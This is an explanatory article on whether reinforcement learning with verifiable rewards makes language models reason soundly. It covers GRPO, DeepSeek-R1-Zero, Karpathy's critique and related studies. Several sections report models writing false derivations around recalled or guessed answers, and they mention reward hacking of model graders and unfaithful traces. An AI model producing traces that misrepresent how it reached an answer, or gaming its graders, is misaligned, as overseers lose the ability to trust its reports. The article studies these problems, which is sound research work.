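# Does Reinforcement Learning Teach Language Models to Reason, or Only to Look as if They Do?

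## How models are trained to reason by rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes some working followed by an answer, the program checks the answer, and training then makes attempts with correct answers more likely and other attempts less likely. Companies use the method to build what they call reasoning models, which write at length before they answer a question in mathematics, programming or science. Some researchers hold that these models have learned to reason, while others hold that they have picked up a way of writing that resembles reasoning and tends to end in right answers. The disagreement starts from the fact that nobody grades the working in the usual form of the method.

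A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Engineers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of existing text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model at this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called the base model. Given a mathematics problem, it can already write something like a solution, because its training text contained many solutions.

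The text that a model writes between the question and its final answer is called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or intermediate tokens. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to names that imply thinking and use the neutral term "derivational trace", shortened here to "trace". The model generates each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so the trace can at least in principle change the answer. Models score better on many tasks when they write a trace first. Kambhampati and colleagues, who are sceptics, accept this as well established but add that the reasons are much less clear.

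### One round of training

DeepSeek used an RLVR algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In each round, the model first attempts a question from the training set G times, where DeepSeek set G to 16. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

A program then gives each attempt a reward. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer, which the model has to put in a box, with a reference answer, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek's team left mathematical proofs out of the training set because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct.

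The rewards now have to become a training signal, and GRPO does this by comparing each attempt with its siblings. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's work, define the advantage of attempt *i* as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

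Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 shows how the signal depends on difficulty:

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
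| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to that round's update.

The last step changes the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write a simplified form of the update:

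$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *q* for the question, and π(*y* | *q*) for the probability that the model assigns to the whole attempt *y*, including both trace and answer. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the same advantage multiplies every term. If a right attempt has 5,000 tokens and an advantage of 1.73, all 5,000 terms are multiplied by 1.73, including those for any wrong steps. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an attempt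 and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but neither measure distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can give different tokens in the same attempt different advantages. It trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate at each point in the text how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek's team said they avoided this second model because it takes a lot of computing resources and because future reward is very hard to estimate in long traces, where a model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of that estimate, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

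An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward grades the steps of the trace. Process rewards need a grader, either people who label each step or a second model that imitates them. Guo and colleagues report that models used as graders are open to reward hacking in large training runs, where the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. They therefore did not use models as graders for the reasoning tasks, for either steps or answers. Instead, a program checked the answer, and they added one other reward, of equal weight, for enclosing the trace in the right pair of markers, whatever the trace contained.

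### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in a preprint in January 2025 and in *Nature* that September, set off the dispute. Before then, developers had usually trained a model on worked examples, many of them from human annotators, before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of solving problems might hold the model back. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, using a prompt in which it asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to produce either.

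Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

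The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. The team asked three experts for words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

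Guo and colleagues attribute the growing length of the model's attempts to "intrinsic adaptation". That is probably right for most of the run, since no reward favoured length as such. But at step 8,200 the team raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that both length and scores jumped as a result. The surge in "wait" came at about the same point. Counts of reflective words may also rise partly because the attempts are longer.

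The famous passage comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as an example of learned rethinking. They argue that the model, given the right incentive, developed the strategy by itself without being taught to reconsider, and they call the episode an aha moment for themselves too. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the word "aha" is no evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The printed excerpt is weak evidence either way, because it omits the steps between the fourth-degree equation, which is correct, and the interjection, and because the fresh start begins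 with the same squaring as before.

The phrase "without example traces" also needs a qualification. DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw none during reinforcement learning, but it had very likely seen plenty before. DeepSeek's preprint acknowledges that the base model's training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, and with it "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though the team had not included these answers on purpose.

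Most people used DeepSeek-R1, the version for the public, rather than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To make it, annotators rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's successful traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model on these texts before reinforcement learning began. Where DeepSeek-R1-Zero tends to write "we" or to avoid the first person, DeepSeek-R1 writes "I". A further reward favoured traces that kept to one language, which slightly lowered performance, and late in training a safety grader evaluated the traces along with the answers. The preprint warns that the vivid style may win unwarranted trust, and that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence in the model. The chatty tone of a DeepSeek-R1 trace is therefore not in itself a sign of spontaneous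 thought, since it comes partly from the annotators.

Other groups quickly took up the recipe. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Gibney (2025) reported that by September 2025 they were trying to apply it to existing models and to extend it beyond mathematics and code.

### Four questions in one

Whether a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero "really reasons" is at least four questions, and a simple sum is enough to distinguish them. DeepSeek's preprint contains a trace for 5 + 4, one of the samples that the team showed to another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to get short traces for easy problems. Paraphrased, the trace starts with 5, adds 4, and gives the total as 9.

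This trace is sound, meaning that its steps are correct and suffice to reach the answer. A different trace for the same sum might read, "Two fives are 10, four is two less than five, take away one, so the answer is 9." Its second step is false, and the third does not follow from it. A program that checks answers gives both traces a reward of 1. In their notation, Wen and colleagues define separate indicators for a correct trace and a correct answer, and set the reward equal to the answer indicator.

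A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the trace by deleting or altering the trace. If DeepSeek's trace is deleted, a large model will presumably still answer 9, since it hardly needs help with 5 + 4. In that case the trace is sound but has no effect on the answer. The faulty trace, however, could affect the answer. If the researcher changes its last step to "take away two" and the model now answers 8, then the model was using the trace despite the bad step. This dependence of the answer on the trace is called causal use, and the example shows that a trace can have it without being sound.

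A trace can be correct at every step and still be a false account of how the model got its answer, in which case it is called unfaithful. Suppose the prompt had contained a note with the answer 9 on it, and the model had copied the note and then written out DeepSeek's trace as if it had done the addition. Nothing in the trace would show that the 9 came from the note, even to a reader who checked the arithmetic line by line.

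The remaining question is whether training added an ability that the base model lacked, and answering it requires comparing the two models rather than examining one trace. Suppose the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the trained model solves it in nine out of ten. The trained model is clearly more useful. But if the base model gets 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so it is hard to say that it could not solve the problem before training. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is in pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. That rise alone doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or now uses an old one more often.

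DeepSeek's own descriptions support both sides of this question. The team writes that reasoning patterns emerge during training, but also that the base model can already produce plausible candidate solutions and that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the good ones. The question was still open in 2026. Some researchers had taken a fall in pass@k at large k as proof that training adds nothing, but *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fall doesn't prove this.

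"Genuine reasoning" has no agreed definition. Each of the main views relies on a different one of these questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. Kambhampati and colleagues set aside human-like reasoning as "hard to pin down" and ask whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in some logical way, beyond shifting the probabilities of the next token. This is close to asking whether the answer depends on the trace, but it also requires the connection to be meaningful. Wen and colleagues ask for soundness, which they take to mean that the trace is logically accurate and complete. People who hope to supervise a model by reading its traces need faithfulness most, and could accept some bad arithmetic to get it. Those who say that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do would still object even if the traces were sound, faithful and used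 by the model to reach its answers.

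## The argument that rewarding answers also rewards wrong steps

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, criticised reinforcement learning for rewarding the wrong steps in a successful attempt along with the right ones. He made the case in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagines a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the answer in the back of the book. Training then raises the probability of everything in those three attempts, including any wrong approaches the model tried before it found the solution.

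Karpathy also objects that the model learns too little from so much work. An attempt may take a minute to generate, but the only feedback is whether the answer was right. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who has solved a problem reviews the work and decides which parts went well and which to do differently next time, and Karpathy knows of nothing like this in current language models.

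Karpathy concludes that reinforcement learning is "terrible", but he thinks everything before it was much worse, because earlier models could only imitate people. Reinforcement learning needs no expert solutions to copy, and he credits it with finding solutions a human might never come up with. He expects the field to need several more advances in training algorithms. In an earlier post, covered in The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he called reward functions unreliable and easy to game but still rated reinforcement learning above imitation and expected its use to grow.

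### A batch of eight attempts

Suppose a model tries to answer "What is 15% of 240?" eight times and gets the right answer, 36, four times. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Attempt | Trace | Final answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10% is 24; 5% is 12; 24 + 12 = 36 | 36 | +1 |
| 4 | 10% is 26; 5% is 10; 26 + 10 = 36 | 36 | +1 |
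| 5 | 10% is 24; 5% is 12; 24 + 12 = 36 | 63 | −1 |
| 6 | 10% is 24; 5% is 14; 24 + 14 = 38 | 38 | −1 |
| 7 | 10% is 24; 5% is 12; 24 + 12 = 34 | 34 | −1 |
| 8 | 10% is 24; 15% is 5 more than that, so 29 | 29 | −1 |

In attempt 4, the model overestimates 10% of 240 by 2 and underestimates 5% by 2, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Its tokens get the same +1 as those of attempts 1 to 3, where the working is correct. Attempt 5 has the same trace as attempts 1 to 3, but the model miscopies the result as 63, so every token of the correct working gets −1.

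The effect on a single token can be worked out. A language model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each candidate token. If several attempts reach the same point, the update pushes the logit of a candidate *v* by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i \left( \mathbf{1}[y_i = v] - \pi(v) \right)$$

where the indicator is 1 if attempt *i* continued with *v* and 0 otherwise, and π(*v*) is the model's probability for *v*. All eight attempts begin with "10% is", and their advantages sum to zero, so the π(*v*) terms cancel. What remains is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that wrote *v*. Seven attempts wrote 24, three with +1 and four with −1, for a total of −1. One wrote 26, for a total of +1. So this batch makes the false 26 more likely and the correct 24 less likely. (The tokens share the model's parameters, so the actual change is less tidy.)

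For the next number, the same sum favors the correct value. Six attempts reach "5% is" after writing 24, and the sum is +1 for the correct 12 and −1 for the incorrect 14. Most attempts that begin with 26 will presumably end in a wrong answer, so the main reply to the argument is that averaging over many attempts undoes such accidents.

Failed attempts usually start well, as all four do here. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong attempts from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. To test whether these openings were worth keeping, they had the model continue from the correct openings of its own failed attempts at the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. The model reached the right answer from at least one opening on 8 questions that it had failed in all 32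 of its original attempts. It got 32 more tries from each opening, so some of this gain probably comes from the extra tries. Still, an outcome reward discourages the good openings as much as the errors that follow them.

Models also often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check right-answer attempts by three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained one model with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. Ding and colleagues note that many automatic checkers can be too strict, objecting to trifles such as unsimplified fractions. They therefore also trained a larger model with outcome rewards and read 20 of its right-answer attempts from each of three tests themselves. They found flaws in 4 of the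 20 from the 2024 AIME, 1 from the 2025 AIME and 10 from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, where guessing is much easier.

More recent and much stronger models also sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This figure is rough, because physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately and agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution had an error. The researchers also asked for the solutions in numbered steps, so they may be tidier than the traces a model produces in training.

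### Four kinds of misstep

These percentages mix different things, some of which may not be faults. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined right-answer solutions by a small model trained with outcome rewards and sorted 131 cases into six types of flaw. Four broader kinds are enough to judge Karpathy's argument: errors that cancel, harmless false statements, detours that the model later abandons, and shortcuts that reach the answer by another route.

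Errors that cancel are a fault by any standard. Mang and colleagues found 22 cases of what they call numerical coincidence. Their example is simplifying 16/64 by striking out both sixes, which happens to give the correct 1/4. Ding and colleagues give a longer example. The problem is to find the sum of a set of positive integers, given that exactly 2,024 finite sets of positive integers have their largest member in that set. The model's counting formula was off by one. It tried the sets {1}, {1, 2} and so on, found none that fitted, and settled on the numbers 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which also adds up to 55. An outcome reward would give this trace full marks, although the method would fail on nearly any other version of the problem.

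Harmless false statements are harder to judge. Mang and colleagues count 15 cases, such as a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question only asks for |x|. The trace is unsound, and a reader who used that value of x in another calculation would go wrong, but the answer to this question is still correct. The reported share of flawed successes depends a good deal on how researchers count such errors. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) let annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), the judges put solutions whose flaws are not "load-bearing" in a separate category, while Yeadon and colleagues count every false claim.

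The most common type in Mang and colleagues' list, with 34 cases, is a missing check, such as dividing by x without first ruling out x = 0. It doesn't fit any of the four kinds well, because the trace may contain no false statement. Yeadon and colleagues do not treat a missing justification as an error in itself.

Karpathy's argument seems weakest when applied to detours, which are mainly what he means by wrong alleys. A model that tries to factor a quadratic, finds no whole-number factors and switches to the formula has written nothing false, and it may not have had a better way to choose a method. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, trying an approach, finding it inadequate and dropping it is exploration, and only a false claim made along the way is an error. Their annotators disagreed about exploratory reasoning more than about anything else in the pilot study.

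Rewarding detours may even be necessary. A model that takes only the steps on the shortest route can solve only problems where it recognises that route at once. And if training removed every dead end from the successful traces, it would also remove every example of recovering from one. But an outcome reward equally reinforces detours that the model had no reason to take. For instance, a trace that checks the same correct sum five times gets the same reward as one that checks it once.

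Shortcuts are the most serious kind of wrong step because they can work repeatedly. Ding and colleagues print a trace in which a model solving for k writes a cubic equation with 24k where it should have 12k. The model tries k = 5, gets 60 instead of 0, writes that there must be a mistake, and then gives 5 as its final answer. The correct equation does have 5 as a solution, but the model did not get it from the algebra it wrote.

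Mang and colleagues call such jumps "miracle steps" and count 21 of them. In another 39 cases, the model also skips the proof. It generalises from a few examples in 21 of these and relies on an assumption it never justifies in the other 18, for example that a triangle is equilateral. To find out where the miracle steps come from, they had the model answer without a reasoning trace and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They suspect that the model had partly memorised the answers before reinforcement learning. The gap is consistent with this, though 64 guesses give the model many chances to be right and 63% is already high.

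Guessing a rule from small cases can be reasonable, as when a contestant who needs only a number tries n = 1, 2 and 3 and extends the pattern. Guessing becomes a fault when a model presents the guess as a proof in its trace, or when the model is relying on recall and the method fails on a new problem. An outcome reward is the same in all three cases if the answer is right.

Ding and colleagues think that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning help at first, because they earn a weak model some rewards before it can produce sound solutions. When they penalised these answers from the start, performance improved more slowly early on but ended up higher. If they are right, the same misstep can help early in training and do harm later.

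### Is this reinforcement learning at all?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) extend the same complaint to the method as a whole. Their group, at Arizona State University, includes Kambhampati. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of situations, such as positions in a chess game, and has to work out which of its moves earned the eventual reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. When the agent is a language model, the situation is the text so far, each move adds one token, and the only reward comes at the end.

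Samineni and colleagues argue that spreading this reward evenly over the tokens skips credit assignment, which means working out how much each token contributed to the result. The task then reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem in which each context calls for one action and that action receives a reward. Here the context is the question and the action is the whole attempt. They conclude that GRPO comes close to filtered supervised fine-tuning. In that method, the model writes several attempts, a program sorts them into right and wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with equal weight on each. The process then repeats with fresh attempts from the updated model.

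To test this, they trained small models with both methods, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For MATH-500, a harder test, they used the models trained on GSM8K. Some of their results, in percent correct:

| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 |
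| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 34.00 | 49.40 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 |

The two methods score close together on GSM8K but differ more on the other tests, once by more than 15 points, so "comparable" is fairer than "equivalent". Samineni and colleagues also trained the two largest models with PPO, which can give different tokens different advantages, and they scored 81.9% and 91.8% on GSM8K. This finer credit assignment therefore brought no visible benefit there, although one would least expect it to matter on grade-school problems with short solutions.

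Finally, they claim that spreading credit evenly across tokens makes traces longer without improving the reasoning. In the version of GRPO they analyse, each token gets the attempt's advantage divided by the number of tokens in the attempt. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a wrong attempt of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens, so training favours longer wrong attempts. It favours shorter right ones, because each token then gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

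In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown run, wrong answers did become much longer after an initial dip, while right answers grew only slightly. This is good evidence that a rising average length need not mean better reasoning. But the effect depends on dividing by length, not just on spreading credit evenly. Wen and colleagues' simplified update has no such division, and Samineni and colleagues mention that a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO removes it. The division also can't explain why right answers grew at all. Samineni and colleagues capped attempts at 1,024 tokens, so their runs can't show why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew to many thousands.

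### What one final reward can teach

The claim that even credit skips credit assignment conflicts with a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let R(*y*) be 1 if attempt *y* has the right answer and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate J on question *q* is the sum of R(*y*) over all possible attempts, each weighted by its probability. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

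$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) \right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts. One attempt may give a very poor estimate of it, but the estimates are unbiased, so over many attempts they average out to the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The proof doesn't require every step in a right attempt to be good. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, leaves this direction unchanged and only shrinks the average estimate, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight.

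Crediting each token separately would not change the estimate either, as Jang (2026) shows in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. The usual rule credits each action with the rewards that come after it. If the only reward comes at the end, every token gets the full R(*y*), just as it does when the whole attempt counts as one action.

The same formula explains the resemblance to supervised fine-tuning. With rewards of 0 and 1, training makes correct attempts more likely, which is the same as fine-tuning on only those attempts, provided that they are freshly sampled from the current model. This resemblance doesn't show that the method lacks something that proper reinforcement learning would have. Samineni and colleagues also infer that the training may only refine abilities the base model already had, but that is a separate question.

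Karpathy's complaint about noise still holds under this test. Jang points out that the variance of the estimate for an attempt of T tokens contains T terms for single tokens and T(T − 1)/2 terms for pairs of tokens. For 5,000 tokens that is about 12.5 million pairs, and in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the error of GRPO's estimate into variation between questions and variation between attempts at the same question. Sampling more attempts per question reduces the noise at first, but when the total number of attempts is fixed, it also leaves fewer questions, so beyond a certain number of attempts per question the estimate gets worse.

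GRPO as engineers run it also has some bias. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, and dividing by length changes how much each attempt counts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies two further sources of bias. The first is that the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. Correcting for this properly would require a weight based on the probability of the whole attempt, but that weight varies so much that engineers use a separate weight for each token instead. The second is that the penalty for drifting from the reference model isn't corrected for this at all. None of these biases specifically favours false steps, although dividing by length favours long failed attempts over short ones.

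A more basic limit of the result is that the gradient estimate is unbiased only for the success rate, which counts only right answers. Errors that cancel out in one attempt rarely do so in others, so they usually lower the success rate, and on average the gradient should discourage them. But a reliable shortcut, such as recalling the answer and writing a false derivation around it, raises the success rate, so an accurate estimate of the gradient will favour it just as it would favour sound reasoning. More attempts per question would reduce the noise in the estimate and so reinforce the shortcut more consistently.

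## The reply that wrong steps lose out on average

A wrong step can earn credit when an attempt happens to reach the right answer, yet lose that credit over many other attempts. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia, stated this idea as a theorem in a June 2025 paper, revised that October. They were responding to the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing reasoning more likely. According to their theorem, an outcome reward, which grades only the final answer, makes sound reasoning traces more common as long as they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do.

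### The theorem

For a given question, let $p_c$ be the share of the model's attempts that have a sound trace. Let α be the chance that an attempt with a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an attempt with an unsound trace. The average reward is then

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1 - p_c)\,\beta$$

The reward is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). In a large group of attempts, the actual mean and standard deviation come close to these values. An attempt with a sound trace earns α on average, so its average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For an unsound trace it is (β − μ)/σ. Writing out μ gives

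$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1 - p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, sound traces have a positive average advantage and unsound traces have a negative one. Wen and colleagues call this condition "logical coherence". They expect it to hold because the base model has already learned strong logical patterns from its training text.

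Four of the eight attempts at 15% of 240 had sound working, and three of those four ended in the right answer, so α is 0.75. One of the four with faulty working was also right, so β is 0.25. With $p_c$ at 0.5, both μ and σ are 0.5, and the formulas give an average of +0.5 for sound traces and −0.5 for unsound ones. The attempt that reached the right answer through faulty working still got +1, and the one with sound working but a miscopied answer still got −1, but the other six outweighed them.

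Wen and colleagues conclude that $p_c$ rises steadily during training. This goes a little further than the formulas, which describe the average signal rather than its effect on the model. The model generates all attempts with the same parameters, so an update that makes one attempt more likely also changes the probabilities of others, some of which may be unsound.

The derivation doesn't depend on what "sound" means, so the same formulas hold if one sorts the attempts into long and short, or into those with and without the word "wait". Wen and colleagues use this to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer. If long traces are right more often than short ones, training makes long traces more likely. An outcome reward therefore reinforces sound reasoning only to the extent that it correlates with right answers. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues described the method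 as "uniquely structured to incentivize logical integrity", which is too strong. In the final version, they claim only that it can encourage correct reasoning.

### When unsound traces do better

Suppose a model has half-memorised the answer to a question. When it recalls the answer and writes a false derivation around it, it is right 90% of the time (β = 0.9). When it works the problem out properly, it is right only 70% of the time (α = 0.7), because it sometimes makes a slip. If half the traces are sound, μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4. Sound traces then have an average advantage of −0.25 and unsound ones +0.25, so training makes sound reasoning rarer.

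Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence "may not always hold", because a base model can have false habits that happen to produce right answers, and training could then reinforce those habits. They don't estimate how often coherence fails, but they suggest human feedback, or guidance from attempts that the model did not write itself, as remedies. The sudden jumps to an answer in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* are plausible examples of such habits, since the model could often guess the answers to those problems without any working.

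The condition can also hold while training reinforces a shortcut, because β is an average over very different unsound traces. Here is a made-up mixture in which α is 0.7 and β only 0.23:

| Kind of trace | Share of attempts | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 0.70 | +0.47 |
| Careless | 40% | 0.05 | −0.83 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0.95 | +0.97 |

Unsound traces as a whole lose here, as the theorem predicts, but the shortcut gains twice as much as the sound traces. Once training removes most of the careless attempts, nearly all the remaining unsound traces are shortcuts. β then approaches 0.95, and the condition fails.

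Wen and colleagues expect the opposite, that α will rise and β will fall during training. α probably will rise, since a model that practises sound methods should make fewer mistakes, and if it rose above 0.95 in the example, training would favour the sound traces. But β need not fall, because training removes the unsound traces that reach wrong answers and keeps those that reach right ones. In the training run that Ding and colleagues followed, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning hardly changed while accuracy rose, so the number of right answers with flawed reasoning must have grown about as fast as the number with sound reasoning.

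### The credit of a single step

The theorem treats each trace as a whole, whereas Karpathy's complaint is about the steps inside it. The same averaging works at that level. Let V be the model's chance of reaching the right answer from some point in the text, and Q(*v*) its chance after it adds the token *v*. Averaged over all the attempts that reach this point, the push on the logit of *v* is

$$\frac{\pi(v)\,\bigl(Q(v) - V\bigr)}{\sigma}$$

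where π(*v*) is the model's probability for *v*. The group's mean reward cancels out. What decides the direction of the push is the change that the token makes in the chance of a right answer, and the same holds for a longer step.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. It tries an approach that doesn't work, which lowers its chance to 30% because it may get stuck or run out of room. It then drops the approach, which raises the chance to 55%, and finds the answer. Every token in this attempt gets the same positive advantage. Over many attempts, however, starting on the bad approach has an expected credit of −0.30, and dropping it has an expected credit of +0.25. So averaging answers Karpathy's objection as far as wrong alleys are concerned, because training makes the model less likely to enter them and more likely to leave once it has.

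This reply does not cover false steps that leave the final answer unaffected. Suppose a problem asks only for |x|, where x is 5. If the model is 80% likely to answer correctly whether it writes 5 or −5, both steps have an expected credit of zero, so training does not discourage the false one on average. Missing justifications are similar. If a model divides by x without ruling out x = 0, adding the check earns no extra reward when the answer stays the same, and it may slightly lower the expected reward if the extra text introduces mistakes. An outcome reward can therefore make a model good at finding answers without teaching it to justify them.

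These are all averages, and a real group is small. In groups with four sound and four unsound attempts, the unsound ones get more right answers about 3% of the time if α is 0.75 and β is 0.25. If α is 0.55 and β is 0.45, this happens 26% of the time, and the two kinds tie another 26% of the time. Training can still pick up such a slight difference, but only over many groups.

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) shows that one flawed success also affects the rest of its group. In the batch of eight, counting the lucky attempt as right gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the grader had rejected it, the three remaining successes would each get +1.29 and each failure −0.77, so the sound successes get too little credit and the failures too much blame. In a group of 16 with eight right answers, one flawed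 success shifts the other attempts' advantages only about half as much. But if the share of flawed successes stays the same, the larger group has two of them, and the distortion is as large as before.

### A metric that checks the trace too

Whether real models meet the condition α > β is an empirical matter, and to study it one has to check traces as well as answers. Wen and colleagues proposed a metric called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It works like pass@k, except that an attempt counts only if both its answer and its trace are right. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, the estimate for K attempts is

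$$1 - \binom{G - D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

In the batch of eight, four attempts had the right answer, and three of those had sound working. For K = 2, Pass@K is 1 − 6/28, or 0.79, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 10/28, or 0.64.

They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a GRPO-style method. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew and then overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which was held after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

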